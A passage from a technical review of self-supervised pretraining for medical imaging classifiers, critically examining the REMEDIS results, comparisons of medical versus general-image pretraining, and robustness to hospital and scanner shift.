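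The proof assumes that the classifier can use everything in the image, but a linear probe can use only what is in the embedding. If colour augmentation has removed information about the stain from the embedding, a probe cannot use the stain as a shortcut, although fine-tuning could restore that information. Pretraining might also help when the labelled set is small. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite work on language in which pretrained models learned more from the few examples that contradict a shortcut. In the table, these examples are the 100 diseased patients at B and the 100 healthy patients at A. A pretrained encoder might learn the sign from them when a network trained from scratch could not, though nothing in the training would make it ignore the hospital.

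The more direct solution is to change the labelled set. Keeping 100 patients of each diagnosis from each hospital would leave 400 of the 2,000, and the hospital would no longer predict the disease. Pretraining may make such a small set sufficient. Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise blond hair, a task where the usual training set links hair colour to sex. They fine-tuned a pretrained network on only 64 photographs, half of which were copies of the other half with the hair colour edited. This classifier was more robust than one fine-tuned on the entire original dataset. Networks trained from scratch needed many more such photographs to reach similar accuracy.

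### Predictions that experiments can check

If augmentations determine what an encoder ignores, scanning or staining the same tissue in two ways should change its embedding less when the encoder was trained with strong colour augmentation than when it was trained to reconstruct pixels. Because the tissue is the same, differences between patients cannot explain the result.

Pretraining should help less with population shift than with acquisition shift. Changing an image's colours can imitate another laboratory's stain, but cropping or recolouring can't make a 50-year-old's brain look like an 85-year-old's. Pretraining could link the two only through unlabelled images of patients of intermediate ages, so the range of patients in the pretraining data should matter more than the number of images.

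Shen and colleagues' theory predicts that classifiers can work well at new hospitals even when the hospital can be identified from their embeddings. The same encoder should do well after training on balanced labels but badly after training on labels in which diagnosis is correlated with hospital. If it does badly in both cases, the problem is the encoder itself.

If the pretrained encoder is good and the distribution shift is large, a linear probe should perform better than ordinary fine-tuning on the external test set and worse on the internal one. Studies that only use fine-tuning may therefore underestimate what pretraining contributes.

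Adding unlabelled images to pretraining should reduce the drop in performance on an unfamiliar scanner, especially if some of the images come from that scanner or similar ones. It should help little when the disease is correlated with one hospital in the labelled training data. Rebalancing the labelled data should help in that case, even if the encoder stays the same.

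## The REMEDIS experiments across six diagnostic tasks

In 2022 Azizi and colleagues, a team led by Google researchers, tested self-supervised pretraining on six diagnostic tasks, using a method they called REMEDIS (Robust and Efficient Medical Imaging with Self-supervision). They scored each classifier on held-out images from its training source and on images from another country, another hospital or, in one task, a later period. The journal version, *Robust and data-efficient generalization of self-supervised machine learning for diagnostic imaging* (2023), reports that REMEDIS improved accuracy on images from the training source by up to 11.5% over "strong supervised baseline models", and that at new sites it needed only 1–33% of the retraining data to match supervised models retrained on all of it. According to the tables in the 2022 preprint, the source of all scores below, the 11.5%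 and the 1% both come from comparisons with the weaker of two baselines.

### Design

REMEDIS has three steps:

1. Train a network on JFT-300M, Google's private collection of 300 million labelled photographs, using a recipe called Big Transfer.
2. Continue training it with SimCLR, the contrastive method that matches altered copies of the same image, on unlabelled medical images of the kind to be diagnosed.
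3. Fine-tune the whole network on labelled images for one diagnostic task.

The strong baseline is the same as REMEDIS except that it skips step 2, the self-supervised training on unlabelled medical images. The researchers searched equally hard for good training settings for both, so the difference between their scores measures what the medical images added. The "standard" baseline also skips step 2, but it starts from ImageNet's roughly one million labelled photographs. Comparing REMEDIS with it therefore mixes the effect of the medical images with the effect of starting from a much larger photograph collection.

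The augmentations in step 2 were random crops, rotations, blur and changes in colour, brightness and contrast. For chest radiographs and mammograms, the researchers added histogram equalisation, which evens out an image's contrast. They also stretched and bent the mammograms to imitate how a breast deforms under pressure.

The table shows where the images came from. Its last column gives the differences between the training and external sources, as the researchers listed them.

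| Task | Unlabelled images | Labelled training source | External source | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin conditions | 207,032 photographs from the training source | US teledermatology service (15,340 cases) | Skin cancer clinics in Australia and New Zealand | Cameras, patients, clinical setting, prevalence |
| Diabetic macular oedema | 2,287,716 retinal photographs from the company EyePACS | Thailand (3,874 images) | Australia | Cameras, patients, prevalence, clinical incentives |
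| Chest radiograph findings | 215,695 studies from a Boston hospital, plus training-source radiographs | Stanford (201,055 images) | NIH | Patients, software and terminology; scanners unknown |
| Lymph node metastases | 50 million patches from 10,705 cases of 32 cancer types | Breast cancer patients (216 cases) | Colorectal cancer patients in Graz, Austria | Scanners, software, prevalence, type of cancer |
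| Colorectal cancer survival | The same 50 million patches | Graz, 1984–2007 (2,236 cases) | Graz, 2008–2013 | Scanners, clinical practice, patient behaviour |
| Breast cancer on mammograms | 77,340 cases from Britain and India | Britain (26,739 cases) | A hospital in Chicago | Scanners, patients, clinical setting, prevalence |

Some of these tasks are harder than they sound. Macular oedema is a swelling of the central retina that doctors normally measure with a three-dimensional scan, but the classifier had to infer it from a flat photograph. The survival classifier predicted from a tissue slide whether a patient would die of the cancer within five years. The mammography classifier predicted whether a biopsy would confirm cancer within 39 months of screening.

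Shen and colleagues' account of why contrastive pretraining helps assumes unlabelled images from both the training source and the external source. None of the six unlabelled pools, as the REMEDIS researchers describe them, includes the external source, so REMEDIS faced a harder test than the theory covers. Mammography may be an exception, because the study lists unlabelled mammograms from the Chicago hospital among its data, although its description of the pretraining pool names only Britain and India. In dermatology, the pool came entirely from the training source, so pretraining included no images from new clinics.

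### Scores without labels from the new site

Azizi and colleagues first tested the classifiers at the new sites without retraining. The skin task uses top-3 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right diagnosis is among the classifier's three top-ranked categories out of 27. The other five tasks use AUC. Each gap is the internal score minus the external score.

| Task | Internal, strong baseline | Internal, REMEDIS | External, strong baseline | External, REMEDIS | External gain | Gap, strong baseline | Gap, REMEDIS |
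|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin conditions | 0.923 | 0.926 | 0.755 | 0.763 | 0.008 | 0.168 | 0.163 |
| Macular oedema | 0.891 | 0.902 | 0.718 | 0.731 | 0.013 | 0.173 | 0.171 |
| Chest radiographs | 0.816 | 0.833 | 0.785 | 0.798 | 0.013 | 0.031 | 0.035 |
| Metastases | 0.916 | 0.954 | 0.791 | 0.876 | 0.085 | 0.125 | 0.078 |
| Survival | 0.699 | 0.748 | 0.664 | 0.712 | 0.048 | 0.035 | 0.036 |
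| Mammograms | 0.869 | 0.870 | 0.711 | 0.725 | 0.014 | 0.158 | 0.145 |

The external score rose in all six tasks, by an average of 0.030, though the gain was under 0.015 in four of them. The unlabelled medical images therefore improved robustness in every task, if robustness means performing better at a new hospital.

The evidence that REMEDIS improves robustness is much weaker if robustness means losing less accuracy on external data. The gap between internal and external scores shrank substantially only for metastases, from 0.125 to 0.078. It widened slightly for chest radiographs and was practically unchanged for survival. In both of these tasks, REMEDIS improved the internal score at least as much as the external one, so it classified better overall but did not transfer better. Across the tasks other than metastases, the external score rose by an average of 0.019 and the internal score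 by 0.016.

Even the small reductions in the gap are uncertain, because the preprint contains two sets of internal scores for the strong baseline. An appendix table lists 0.883 instead of 0.891 for macular oedema and 0.855 instead of 0.869 for mammograms. With those figures, REMEDIS has the wider gap in both tasks, by 0.006 and 0.001, and the gap shrinks in only two of the six tasks. The statistical tests in the appendix do not show which figure is right, because for the internal mammography scores one test detects no difference between REMEDIS and the strong baseline and another detects a very clear one.

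Effective robustness is external performance beyond what a model's internal score predicts. Measuring it requires a line fitted to many ordinary models, but the study has only two baselines per task. For metastases, the standard baseline had an AUC of 0.856 internally and 0.757 externally. A line through the two baselines on the logit scale predicts an external AUC of about 0.82 for a model with REMEDIS's internal score. REMEDIS reached 0.876, so it probably gained effective robustness, although two points are a poor basis for a line. For chest radiographs, the two baselines' scores are too similar to define a useful line. For survival prediction, the standard baseline is better internally and worse externally, so the line would predict worse external performance from a better internal score.

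The study's narrow confidence intervals can also mislead. For survival, the 95% interval around REMEDIS's external AUC is 0.710 to 0.714, but this measures how much the score varies between repeated training runs tested on the same patients. The external test set had only 168 patients, and by a standard formula, an AUC of 0.712 from that many patients is uncertain by at least 0.08 in either direction. The difference between two models is less uncertain because both were tested on the same patients, but it is still more uncertain than the published interval suggests.

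The study's own tests give inconsistent support for the skin result. The appendix lists *p*-values of 0.013, 0.027 and 0.14 for what appears to be the same external comparison between REMEDIS and the strong baseline. A *p*-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the methods were equal, and 0.14 would not normally count as evidence of a difference.

### Why the tissue slides gained most

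The two tasks with tissue slides gained 0.085 and 0.048, several times as much as any other task. Scarce labels are one likely reason. The metastasis classifier had only 216 labelled training cases, while the chest radiograph classifier had 201,055 labelled images. A network trained on that many labelled radiographs has less to learn from unlabelled ones. The relation is loose, however, since the macular oedema task also had relatively few labelled images but gained little.

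The variety of the unlabelled images may matter too. The labelled metastasis cases were all breast cancer and the external ones all colorectal cancer, while the pretraining pool covered 32 cancer types. Pretraining could therefore have exposed the encoder to tissue that was absent from the labelled set. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect pretraining to help in such cases, because the classifier has to extrapolate. In dermatology, where the pool contained nothing from outside the training source, the gain was the smallest across the six tasks.

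Network size is another possible explanation for the pathology gain. To save computing, the researchers used a small network, ResNet-50, for the tissue slides and a much larger one for the other tasks. They acknowledge that with the larger network, training on JFT photographs alone sometimes came close to REMEDIS. On the external skin images, the difference between REMEDIS and the strong baseline was statistically much clearer with the small network than with the large one. A larger network might also shrink the pathology gain, but the study has no results showing by how much.

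On some tasks, much of the improvement came from pretraining on a larger collection of photographs. Replacing ImageNet with JFT, without any medical pretraining, raised the external score by 0.017 for skin conditions and 0.033 for macular oedema, in both cases more than SimCLR pretraining on medical images then added. For metastases, JFT added 0.034 and SimCLR a further 0.085. JFT made no difference on chest radiographs.

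Combining the two kinds of pretraining did not always improve on SimCLR alone. Azizi and colleagues tested SimCLR without the JFT photographs in four of the tasks, and they conclude that REMEDIS outperformed both of its components. It mostly did, but their test statistics show that SimCLR alone scored significantly higher than the full method with the small network on external chest radiographs. The two were statistically indistinguishable on internal metastasis slides.

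SimCLR is probably not essential either. In Google's account of the work, Azizi and colleagues report that three other self-supervised methods, MoCo-V2, RELIC and Barlow Twins, also improved on the strong baseline for skin conditions, macular oedema and chest radiographs. Self-training, another way of using unlabelled images, was less reliable. It trains one classifier on the labelled images, uses it to predict labels for the unlabelled ones, and then trains a second classifier on both sets. The researchers tried it only on the skin task, where it nearly matched REMEDIS with the large network but fell behind with the small one.

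### What the external tests can isolate

All the external tests used archived images, so they simulate deploying a classifier at a new clinic. They also change several things at once. The American and Australasian skin photographs, for example, differ in their cameras, patients, mix of diseases and labels. A panel of dermatologists labelled the American cases from the images, while the Australasian diagnoses came from biopsies. A gain of 0.008 across all these changes doesn't show which of them pretraining helped with.

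This limits some conclusions others have drawn from the study. *Foundation models in ophthalmology*, a review, credits REMEDIS with a framework for models that generalise better to different ethnic groups, because the macular oedema classifier improved in two external populations, the Australian patients and a smaller group of 323 patients in India. Both groups differed in ethnicity from the Thai training patients, but their images also came from different cameras and from countries with different rates of disease. The improvement could be entirely due to better handling of the different cameras.

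The survival task is the closest to a controlled comparison, because both sets of slides came from the Medical University of Graz and only the years differ. It tests whether a classifier keeps working as scanners and treatment change at one institution, which matters to hospitals, but it does not test transfer to a new one. Excluding this task lowers the average external gain slightly, from 0.030 to 0.027.

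The metastasis task has a second external set with a smaller shift, made up of 273 Camelyon17 slides from patients with breast cancer, like those in the training set. REMEDIS again scored higher than the strong baseline, so its advantage on this task does not depend on the switch to colorectal cancer.

### Retraining with labels from the new site

A hospital that adopts a classifier can label some of its own images and retrain on them. Azizi and colleagues simulated this by fine-tuning each model on 10%, 20%, 50% or all of the labelled training images from the external source. They then asked how many of those images REMEDIS needed to match the strong baseline trained on all of them.

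| Task | Labelled training set at new site | Strong baseline, 10% of labels | Strong baseline, all labels | REMEDIS, all labels | Share REMEDIS needed to match the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin conditions | 17,322 cases | 0.817 | 0.844 | 0.864 | 33.2% |
| Macular oedema | 2,524 images | 0.740 | 0.755 | 0.816 | 7.2% |
| Chest radiographs | 27,978 images | 0.809 | 0.825 | 0.835 | 16.8% |
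| Metastases | 2,577 cases | 0.879 | 0.905 | 0.958 | 5.7% |
| Survival | 402 cases | 0.717 | 0.760 | 0.798 | 14.1% |
| Mammograms | 17,178 cases | 0.720 | 0.734 | 0.750 | 8.7% |

The results with retraining are stronger than those without it. REMEDIS needed at most a third of the new site's labels to match the baseline retrained on all of them, and with all the labels it beat the baseline on every task. For macular oedema, its advantage grew from 0.013 without new labels to 0.061 with all of them. Pretraining seems to have done more to make the encoder easy to adapt to a new site than to make the original classifier robust to the change.

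To match the strong baseline, REMEDIS needed between 5.7% and 33.2% of the labels, or roughly 3 to 18 times fewer. Azizi and colleagues report a headline range of 1–33%, or 3 to 100 times less data, but its lower end comes from the comparison with the standard baseline. On mammograms, REMEDIS needed 1.4% of the labels (interval 0% to 4.9%) to match a fully retrained network that had started from ImageNet. The 11.5% improvement in internal accuracy is also relative to the standard baseline, and reflects a rise from 0.856 to 0.954 on metastases. Against the strong baseline, the largest internal improvement was 7.0%, in survival prediction.

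The lowest shares, 5.7%, 7.2% and 8.7% of the labels, are also estimates, because the tables have no scores between 0% and 10%. These estimates are consistent with a straight line between the scores at 0% and 10%, but the true curve may bend.

A hospital would need more labels than these shares of the training set, because the researchers chose the training settings for each new site using all of its training labels and evaluated them on a separate labelled validation set. For macular oedema, 7.2% of the training set is about 180 images, but the validation set had 643. For metastases, 5.7% is about 150 cases, against 1,295 for validation. A hospital with only 180 labelled images could not have tuned the settings this way. Azizi and colleagues rightly point out that settings tuned for the full dataset may not suit small fractions of it, so REMEDIS could do even better if tuned separately for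 each fraction.

A small number of local labels often helped more than the pretraining. On skin conditions (0.817 against 0.763), macular oedema and chest radiographs, the strong baseline retrained on a tenth of the new site's labels clearly beat REMEDIS without any new labels. The two were about level on the tissue slides, where a tenth of the survival data is only 40 patients, and REMEDIS was slightly ahead on mammograms. Collecting a few hundred or a few thousand labels from the new hospital is therefore at least as useful as the SimCLR step, and the REMEDIS results show that the two work well together.

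Retraining also shows how much of each gap comes from unfamiliar images. On chest radiographs, the small gap vanished, with the fully retrained models scoring slightly higher at the NIH than the original models had at Stanford. On mammograms, the gap barely changed, as REMEDIS reached only 0.750 after training on all 17,178 American cases, far below its 0.870 in Britain. The American cases may be harder to classify or have noisier labels, in which case no pretraining could have closed the gap.

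### Comparison with clinicians and the claimed savings

For three tasks the researchers had an estimate of how well clinicians perform, and compared the models with it.

In dermatology, the estimate of the clinicians' average was 0.650, with an interval from 0.545 to 0.755. REMEDIS scored 0.763 at the Australasian clinics without any new labels, while the strong baseline scored 0.755 and the standard baseline 0.738. All three exceeded the clinicians' average, so the comparison is no evidence for medical pretraining. It may also be unfair, because the researchers scored the models against biopsy diagnoses but calculated the clinicians' figure by comparing one dermatologist with a panel of others.

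The survival result is more favourable to REMEDIS. The clinicians' estimated average was 0.684, with an interval from 0.639 to 0.716. Without new labels, REMEDIS scored 0.712 and the strong baseline 0.664, so only REMEDIS exceeded the clinicians' average. To reach the top of the interval, REMEDIS needed about 1% of the new labels and the strong baseline 9.9%.

On chest radiographs, none of the models reached the preprint's stated threshold for matching clinicians, which is the lower end of the clinicians' AUC interval (0.843 to 0.894). REMEDIS scored only 0.835 even with all of the NIH labels. Yet the preprint reports that REMEDIS reached the threshold with 4.2% of the labels, the strong baseline with 9.4% and the standard baseline with 42.7%. On the study's curves, all three percentages correspond to an AUC of about 0.808, so the researchers seem to have used a lower threshold than the one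 they state.

Azizi and colleagues also calculated how much specialist time and money REMEDIS would save on labelling. They multiplied the number of images that would not need labels by the time a specialist takes to label each one, and then by the specialist's average hourly wage. A dermatologist takes about 60 seconds per case, so labelling all 17,322 Australasian cases would take 289 hours, and labelling only a third of them would save 193 hours. Across the six tasks, the savings total about 6,100 hours and just over $1 million, with the metastasis slides accounting for nearly half of the hours.

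These sums are best read as rough illustrations. For four of the six tasks, the new site's labels came from something other than specialists reading the images: biopsies for skin and mammography, retinal scans for macular oedema, and patient outcomes for survival. On these tasks a hospital would mainly save waiting time, which may matter more than wages, since the researchers note that the survival cases took five years to collect. The calculation also leaves out the validation labels and the cost of pretraining, which took up to seven days on 256 cores of Google's specialised processors for the largest image collections. Azizi and colleagues call for health-economic studies, since their data were retrospective and deployment brings other costs.

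### Results for groups of patients

The researchers also split the results by age and sex for skin conditions, and by age and breast density for mammograms. They report that REMEDIS performed more evenly across the dermatology groups than the supervised baselines did. On mammograms, they report that it improved the score for every group except a couple of density categories. The caption for these results contradicts the text by describing the improvement as consistent across all groups.

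Some groups were too small to support either version. The external mammography data included only 71 cases in the densest category, and cancer is rare among screened patients. The external skin data included only 186 cases from people aged 18 to 30. The researchers describe the analysis as exploratory, and it doesn't cover skin colour or ethnicity, although the skin and retinal classifiers were transferred between countries with different populations. They suggest that the pretraining had not picked up spurious correlations, but classifiers with similar scores across age groups could still be relying on differences between cameras or clinics.

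### The released encoders and an outside test

The exact encoders that produced these results are not public. In *Medical AI Research Foundations*, Azizi, Freyberg and colleagues (2023) released versions for chest radiographs and tissue slides only. They trained these on public medical images, starting from public photograph collections because JFT is private. On the skin task, a network that started from ImageNet-21K, the larger of the two public collections, was competitive with the JFT version, but the study has no such comparison for radiographs or tissue. According to the release notes, the models may still fail on data from unseen environments, and their effect on fairness is an open question.

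Researchers have continued to use the REMEDIS release. For example, *Prospective evaluation of multimodal respiratory failure prediction* (2026) tests REMEDIS and other encoders on chest radiographs.

An outside group, Yuan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), found less benefit than Google had. In *Rethinking Domain‐Specific Pretraining by Supervised or Self‐Supervised Learning for Chest Radiograph Classification*, they tested whether medical encoders help to choose which radiographs to label when a hospital starts with no labels. They compared REMEDIS, and a second encoder trained on labelled radiographs, with similar networks trained on ImageNet. The two diagnostic tasks were COVID-19 and pneumonia in psychiatric patients. In six of eight experiments, the medical encoders were no better than the ImageNet ones at choosing images.

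Yuan and colleagues also trained classifiers on the embeddings, leaving the encoders unchanged. In seven of eight cases, these classifiers could not match those trained on the original images, whether the encoder was medical or general. Azizi and colleagues always fine-tuned the whole network, so this finding does not contradict the retraining results. But a hospital should not expect the same savings from using REMEDIS as a fixed encoder.

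## Comparisons of medical and general images for pretraining

In two of the REMEDIS tasks, pretraining on a larger collection of everyday photographs raised the score on external data more than adding medical images afterwards did. Developers deciding whether to pretrain on medical images therefore need to know how much those images would improve the best general-purpose network available.

Many studies make an easier comparison, between a self-supervised medical network and one trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs. The two networks differ in their training images, training task and often training time, and any of these differences could explain a better score.

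### ImageNet labels as the baseline

An earlier study by some of the REMEDIS researchers, *Big Self-Supervised Models Advance Medical Image Classifications* (Azizi, Mustafa and colleagues, 2021), separated the effect of the pretraining images from that of the pretraining task. The researchers pretrained the same large network, a ResNet-152, in several ways, then fine-tuned the whole network on labelled images. They fine-tuned it either to identify the skin condition in a patient's photographs, out of 27 categories, or to detect five findings on chest radiographs from CheXpert, a public collection from Stanford. All the self-supervised versions used SimCLR. The medical images used for pretraining were either 454,295 photographs from the service that supplied the labelled skin cases or the CheXpert training radiographs without their labels.

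The table gives the internal scores after pretraining runs of standard length.

| Pretraining | Skin conditions, accuracy | Chest radiographs, mean AUC |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet with labels | 63.4% | 0.7625 |
| ImageNet, self-supervised | 66.4% | 0.7671 |
| Medical images, self-supervised | 66.4% | 0.7683 |
| ImageNet, then medical images, both self-supervised | 68.3% | 0.7689 |

Most of the improvement over supervised ImageNet pretraining did not require medical images. Self-supervised pretraining on the same ImageNet photographs raised accuracy on the skin task by 3.0 points, and adding unlabelled skin photographs raised it by another 1.9. For chest radiographs, the corresponding gains in AUC were 0.0046 and 0.0018, and the second is not much larger than the variation between repeated runs. Comparing only supervised ImageNet pretraining with self-supervised pretraining on both ImageNet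 and medical images would make the whole improvement appear to come from the medical images.

Pretraining on skin photographs alone matched pretraining on ImageNet with about a third as many images. Pretraining on ImageNet and then on skin photographs had the advantage of more computation, because it involved two rounds of pretraining. When Azizi and colleagues trained for longer on the skin photographs, the benefit of starting from ImageNet shrank, so part of that benefit was shorter training time.

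The study's main reported gain for skin conditions, from 63.4% to 70.0%, also reflects longer training and a change to the matching task. The network matched two different photographs of the same patient instead of two altered copies of one photograph, so real differences in lighting, camera angle and body part replaced simulated ones. This is an attractive way to prepare a network for acquisition shift, but there is little evidence that it works. In runs of standard length, it raised internal accuracy by 1.2 points with one network and by 0.1 with another.

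Azizi and colleagues also tested the chest classifiers on NIH radiographs without retraining them. Self-supervised pretraining on photographs helped, pretraining on radiographs helped more, and pretraining on both helped most. The improvement over the baseline was larger at NIH than at Stanford, and the skin classifiers showed a similar trend at clinics in Australia and New Zealand. Pretraining on medical images therefore seems to have improved robustness in a way that an internal test would have largely missed, even though none of the pretraining radiographs came from NIH.

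### Two chest radiograph studies with matched networks

Bouaziz, Chebouba and Himeur (2026), in *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?*, compared two ways of pretraining a much smaller network, ResNet-18. One version was pretrained on ImageNet with labels, and the other on unlabelled chest radiographs with BYOL, which, like DINO, trains a network to match a slowly changing average of itself. They then trained both versions on NIH labels and tested them on CheXpert, using seven findings that the two collections share.

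With a linear probe, the external AUC was 0.82 for the ImageNet network and 0.87 for the BYOL network. When the researchers also retrained the last block of each network, the AUCs rose to 0.85 and 0.88, and the advantage of pretraining on radiographs shrank from 0.05 to 0.03. Some of the ImageNet network's disadvantage was in its final layers, which retraining on labelled radiographs could partly correct.

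The architecture was the same in both cases, but the amount of data and computing may have differed. The paper doesn't name the radiographs used for pretraining, so they may have included some from CheXpert, the target collection. It gives no NIH scores for this comparison, so it is unclear whether the generalisation gap shrank or the network improved on both collections. The four scores are single estimates, and Bouaziz and colleagues do not claim statistical significance because they no longer have the results of the individual runs.

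In a supplementary experiment on a longer list of CheXpert findings, 13 encoders had average AUCs between 0.48 and 0.51, which is no better than guessing. The experiment used different labels and settings from the main one, so it doesn't contradict that result, but it is another reason for caution. Networks of this kind normally do much better on CheXpert, and such uniform failure suggests a fault in the data or the code.

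Bouaziz and Chebouba (2026) report a larger gain in the second study, *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction*. They continued training an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 with a version of SimCLR on radiographs from NIH and CheXpert, then froze the encoder and trained a linear classifier on NIH labels to detect pneumonia. On a collection from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), the mean AUC over three runs was 0.674 (standard deviation 0.015) with the original ImageNet encoder and 0.780 (standard deviation 0.020) after the additional pretraining.

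The networks again had the same architecture, but only one received extra training on extra images. A frozen ImageNet encoder is also a weak baseline, since its weights were never adapted to greyscale chest images. The experiment shows that 20 further passes through a large set of radiographs are better than no further training, but it can't show whether the same amount of further training on photographs would have helped less.

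The test is also less external than it appears, because the RSNA built its collection from NIH radiographs, which radiologists relabelled. The pretraining, labelled training and test images therefore all come from the same hospital, and some test images may have been in the pretraining set. Label quality changed most between training and testing. This would help explain why the same classifier had an AUC of only 0.622 on NIH's own validation images, where software had extracted the labels from reports. That validation set contained 27 cases of pneumonia.

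The study's only test set from a different hospital contains 202 CheXpert radiographs. Eight of them show pneumonia, which is too few to rank the methods.

### Erasing the hospital signature

Bouaziz and Chebouba found that pretraining made the encoder more useful for detecting pneumonia but did not remove information about which hospital a radiograph came from. A linear probe trained on the pretrained encoder's embeddings distinguished NIH from CheXpert radiographs with 98.9% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

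Two design choices rewarded the encoder for keeping the hospital signature. The only augmentations were cropping and small rotations, which did not disguise the signature because both views of a radiograph kept the same brightness and contrast. Each batch also contained equal numbers of images from the two hospitals, so the encoder could rule out about half of the wrong candidates by recognising the hospital.

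The researchers then tried to remove the signature by adversarial training, which works as follows:

1. A small extra classifier receives the encoder's embedding and learns to name the hospital.
2. The training algorithm calculates how the encoder would need to change to make that classifier more accurate.
3. It changes the encoder in the opposite direction, so that the hospital becomes harder to name.
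4. Meanwhile, the encoder continues to learn from the ordinary matching task.

The combined loss is

*L* = *L*_match + *w* · *L*_hospital,

where *L*_match is the SimCLR loss, *L*_hospital is the extra classifier's error and *w* sets the strength of the adversarial part. The reversal in step 3 applies only to the encoder. Bouaziz and Chebouba chose *w* = 0.2 after a short search that took account of accuracy on labelled images from the target side, information that a developer facing a new hospital would lack.

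Even with that help, the method gave no reliable benefit. The probe's accuracy fell from 98.9% to 85.0%, still far above chance. The average AUC on the RSNA images fell from 0.780 to 0.724, and its standard deviation across the three runs grew from 0.020 to 0.096. On the small CheXpert set the AUC rose from 0.731 to 0.800, but the set has only eight cases of pneumonia, so the gain could easily be luck.

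Shen and colleagues' theory may explain why erasing the signature had so little effect. All the labelled images came from NIH, so the classifier could not learn to use the hospital as a shortcut to the diagnosis, and the adversarial training had no such shortcut to remove. A better test would use labelled images from both hospitals, with pneumonia much more common at one of them, as in Zech and colleagues' experiments.

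Adversarial training can also remove medical information. In the images used here, software had labelled 2.4% of the CheXpert radiographs as pneumonia but only 0.9% of NIH's. Signs of pneumonia are weak evidence that a radiograph came from CheXpert, so training an encoder to remove information about the hospital may also suppress those signs. The conflict between removing hospital information and keeping medical information grows with the difference in disease rates, as does the danger of a shortcut.

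Bouaziz and colleagues found similar instability when they used unlabelled CheXpert images to make NIH and CheXpert embeddings harder to distinguish. The AUC on CheXpert rose early in training, then fell as they increased the adversarial pressure. In a separate test on the OpenI collection, they tried to remove information about each image's folder, a rough proxy for its source. The method that removed the most information also reduced diagnostic accuracy the most.

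### Larger collections of photographs

A general-purpose network can become more robust without any medical pretraining. In *Supervised Transfer Learning at Scale for Medical Imaging* (2021), Mustafa, Loh and colleagues varied both the size of the network and the number of labelled photographs used for pretraining. They fine-tuned each network on skin conditions, chest radiographs or mammograms and tested it on images from other sources. The small network in the table has about 24 million weights and the large one about 380 million. ImageNet has 1.3 million photographs, and JFT, the collection used in REMEDIS, has 300 million.

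| Network and photographs | Skin, external accuracy | Mammograms, external AUC | Chest, internal AUC | Chest, external AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, ImageNet | 23.6% | 0.718 | 0.765 | 0.728 |
| Small, JFT | 26.0% | 0.732 | 0.766 | 0.755 |
| Large, ImageNet | 27.7% | 0.739 | 0.769 | 0.756 |
| Large, JFT | 28.6% | 0.745 | 0.774 | 0.769 |

On chest radiographs, the internal AUC rose by 0.009 from the first row to the last, while the external AUC rose by 0.041. The generalisation gap fell from 0.037 to 0.005. Larger networks and more photographs thus improved both the external score and the gap, the two measures of robustness. In REMEDIS, adding unlabelled radiographs raised the external chest score by 0.013 but slightly widened the gap.

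Network size mattered more than the choice of photograph collection in this experiment. With ImageNet pretraining, the larger network outperformed the smaller one by 4.1 points on skin conditions, 0.021 on mammograms and 0.028 on chest radiographs. Replacing ImageNet with JFT improved the larger network by a further 0.9 points, 0.006 and 0.013 respectively, and the smaller network by 2.4 points, 0.014 and 0.027. Mustafa and colleagues did not try to equalise data or computing because they were studying scale.

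Another of their results shows why comparisons of pretraining images need matching architectures. Their standard baseline was as large as the small network in the table and had learned from the same ImageNet photographs. The two networks differed mainly in their normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside a network within a stable range. The baseline's chest AUC was 0.762 internally and 0.750 externally. The small network's was slightly better internally, at 0.765, but much worse externally, at 0.728. A technical detail unrelated to the pretraining images therefore changed the external AUC by 0.022, more than many of the gains that other studies attribute to medical images.

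Medical pretraining can have almost no advantage over a strong enough general-purpose model. Azizi and colleagues compared their best self-supervised networks with one trained on ImageNet-21K, a collection of 14 million labelled photographs. On skin conditions, the general-purpose network reached 68.5% and the best medical network 70.0%. On chest radiographs, their AUCs were 0.7720 and 0.7729 respectively. These were internal tests, and the general-purpose network was larger, with 382 million weights against 233 million.

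More recent general-purpose models combine scale with self-supervised training. In *Enhancing diagnostic deep learning via self-supervised pretraining*, Tayebi Arasteh, Misera and colleagues (2024) tested DINOv2, which was pretrained on 142 million unlabelled images, most of them everyday photographs. They fine-tuned it on six chest radiograph datasets from the United States, Germany, Spain and Vietnam, totalling more than 800,000 images. On all six, it outperformed a network pretrained on ImageNet-21K's labels, by 0.003 to 0.025 in AUC.

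They also compared DINOv2 with a network pretrained on 210,625 labelled chest radiographs from MIMIC-CXR, a Boston collection. Which network performed better depended on how many labelled images were available for fine-tuning.

| Collection | Labelled training images | AUC, DINOv2 | AUC, labelled radiographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| VinDr-CXR, Vietnam | 15,000 | 0.916 | 0.945 |
| ChestX-ray14, NIH | 86,524 | 0.780 | 0.787 |
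| PadChest, Spain | 88,480 | 0.879 | 0.893 |
| CheXpert, Stanford | 128,356 | 0.800 | 0.795 |
| UKA-CXR, Germany | 153,537 | 0.885 | 0.883 |

The network pretrained on medical images did better than the one pretrained on general images on the three smaller collections and slightly worse on the two larger ones. This would be expected if medical pretraining mainly makes up for missing labels. One passage of the paper describes the reverse pattern, but the paper's scores clearly show this one. Because the five collections also differ in their patients and findings, they can't establish the collection size at which the advantage reverses.

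All three networks in the study were vision transformers of the same basic size, although some divided the image into 14-pixel patches and others into 16-pixel ones. Their training data and computing differed greatly. DINOv2 was trained on nearly 700 times as many images as the medical network, which makes the medical network's performance impressive. However, the medical network was pretrained with labels, so the comparison does not show how well pretraining on unlabelled medical images works. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues also tested each classifier on the same collection that supplied its fine-tuning labels, so none of the tests was external, even though the six collections span three continents.

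### Self-supervised training on both kinds of image

To isolate the effect of the images, a study has to use self-supervised training on both general and medical images. Srinivasan, Strodthoff and colleagues did this in *To pretrain or not?* (2022) for diabetic retinopathy, in which diabetes damages the blood vessels of the retina. They used one architecture, ResNet-50, and one self-supervised method, MoCo-v2, which is related to SimCLR. They fine-tuned the networks on retinal photographs from EyePACS, then tested them on other EyePACS images and on 1,744 images from Messidor-2, which were taken in another region with different cameras.

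Self-supervised pretraining on ImageNet gave the best results on both the internal and external test sets, closely followed by supervised pretraining on ImageNet. Self-supervised pretraining on retinal photographs did worse than either. The ranking was roughly the same on both test sets, so pretraining on retinal images gave no special protection against a change of cameras and patients.

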